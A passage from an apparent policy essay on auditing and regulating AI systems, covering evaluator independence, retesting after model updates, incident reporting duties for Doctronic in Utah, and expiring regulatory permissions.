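Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to prevent this kind of shopping. They also propose disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry, and a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. In Utah's agreement with Nolla, the state vets the outside auditors who receive the company's data.

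An assigned evaluator may know the model less well than one the developer would have picked, and the developer can't refuse an evaluator it distrusts. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with deep access could leak a company's secrets or unintentionally carry know-how to a rival. The company's staff also have to spend time supervising evaluators, which they may have no experience of doing.

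Retesting after updates prevents a developer from passing with one model and selling another. But if every monthly update needed five days of tests, users would wait 60 days a year for improvements, some of them safety fixes. A sensible rule would let a developer install an urgent fix at once and test it afterwards. For other updates, the depth of the test can depend on the size of the change. Charnock and colleagues think the lowest level of access might be enough for a minor update, and Brundage and colleagues would combine automatic checks for small changes with a full review after a new release or a serious incident. Developers would then have a reason to call every change minor, so the examiner has to check a few of those claims.

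Examiners can learn from incident reports what the tests missed. Doctronic must send Utah a monthly report with how often doctors agreed with the AI, a random selection of cases, and any complaint or patient harm that it learns about. The last requirement is the weakest, because a company that doesn't look for harm has little to report. If each report brings a penalty, companies will look even less. A regulator can punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, though this means being lenient with some companies that have hurt people. Attackers can also learn what works from published incident details.

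Safety milestones are easier to enforce if permission expires, because a developer that wants to continue then has to produce the evidence. Drug companies, by contrast, have often been years late with the post-approval trials they promised. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a company must report on safety and public health benefits by the end of the 11th month, and must request and justify any extension. Patients could lose a service that works if the office is slow to answer, but if it hurries, it may approve something it should have stopped, as the FDA seems to have done with some drugs just before its deadlines.

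Expiry also creates work every year, even when nothing has gone wrong. Utah has asked outside experts to help it evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. If the state accepted them all and each renewal took one official two weeks, renewals would take about 80 weeks of work a year.
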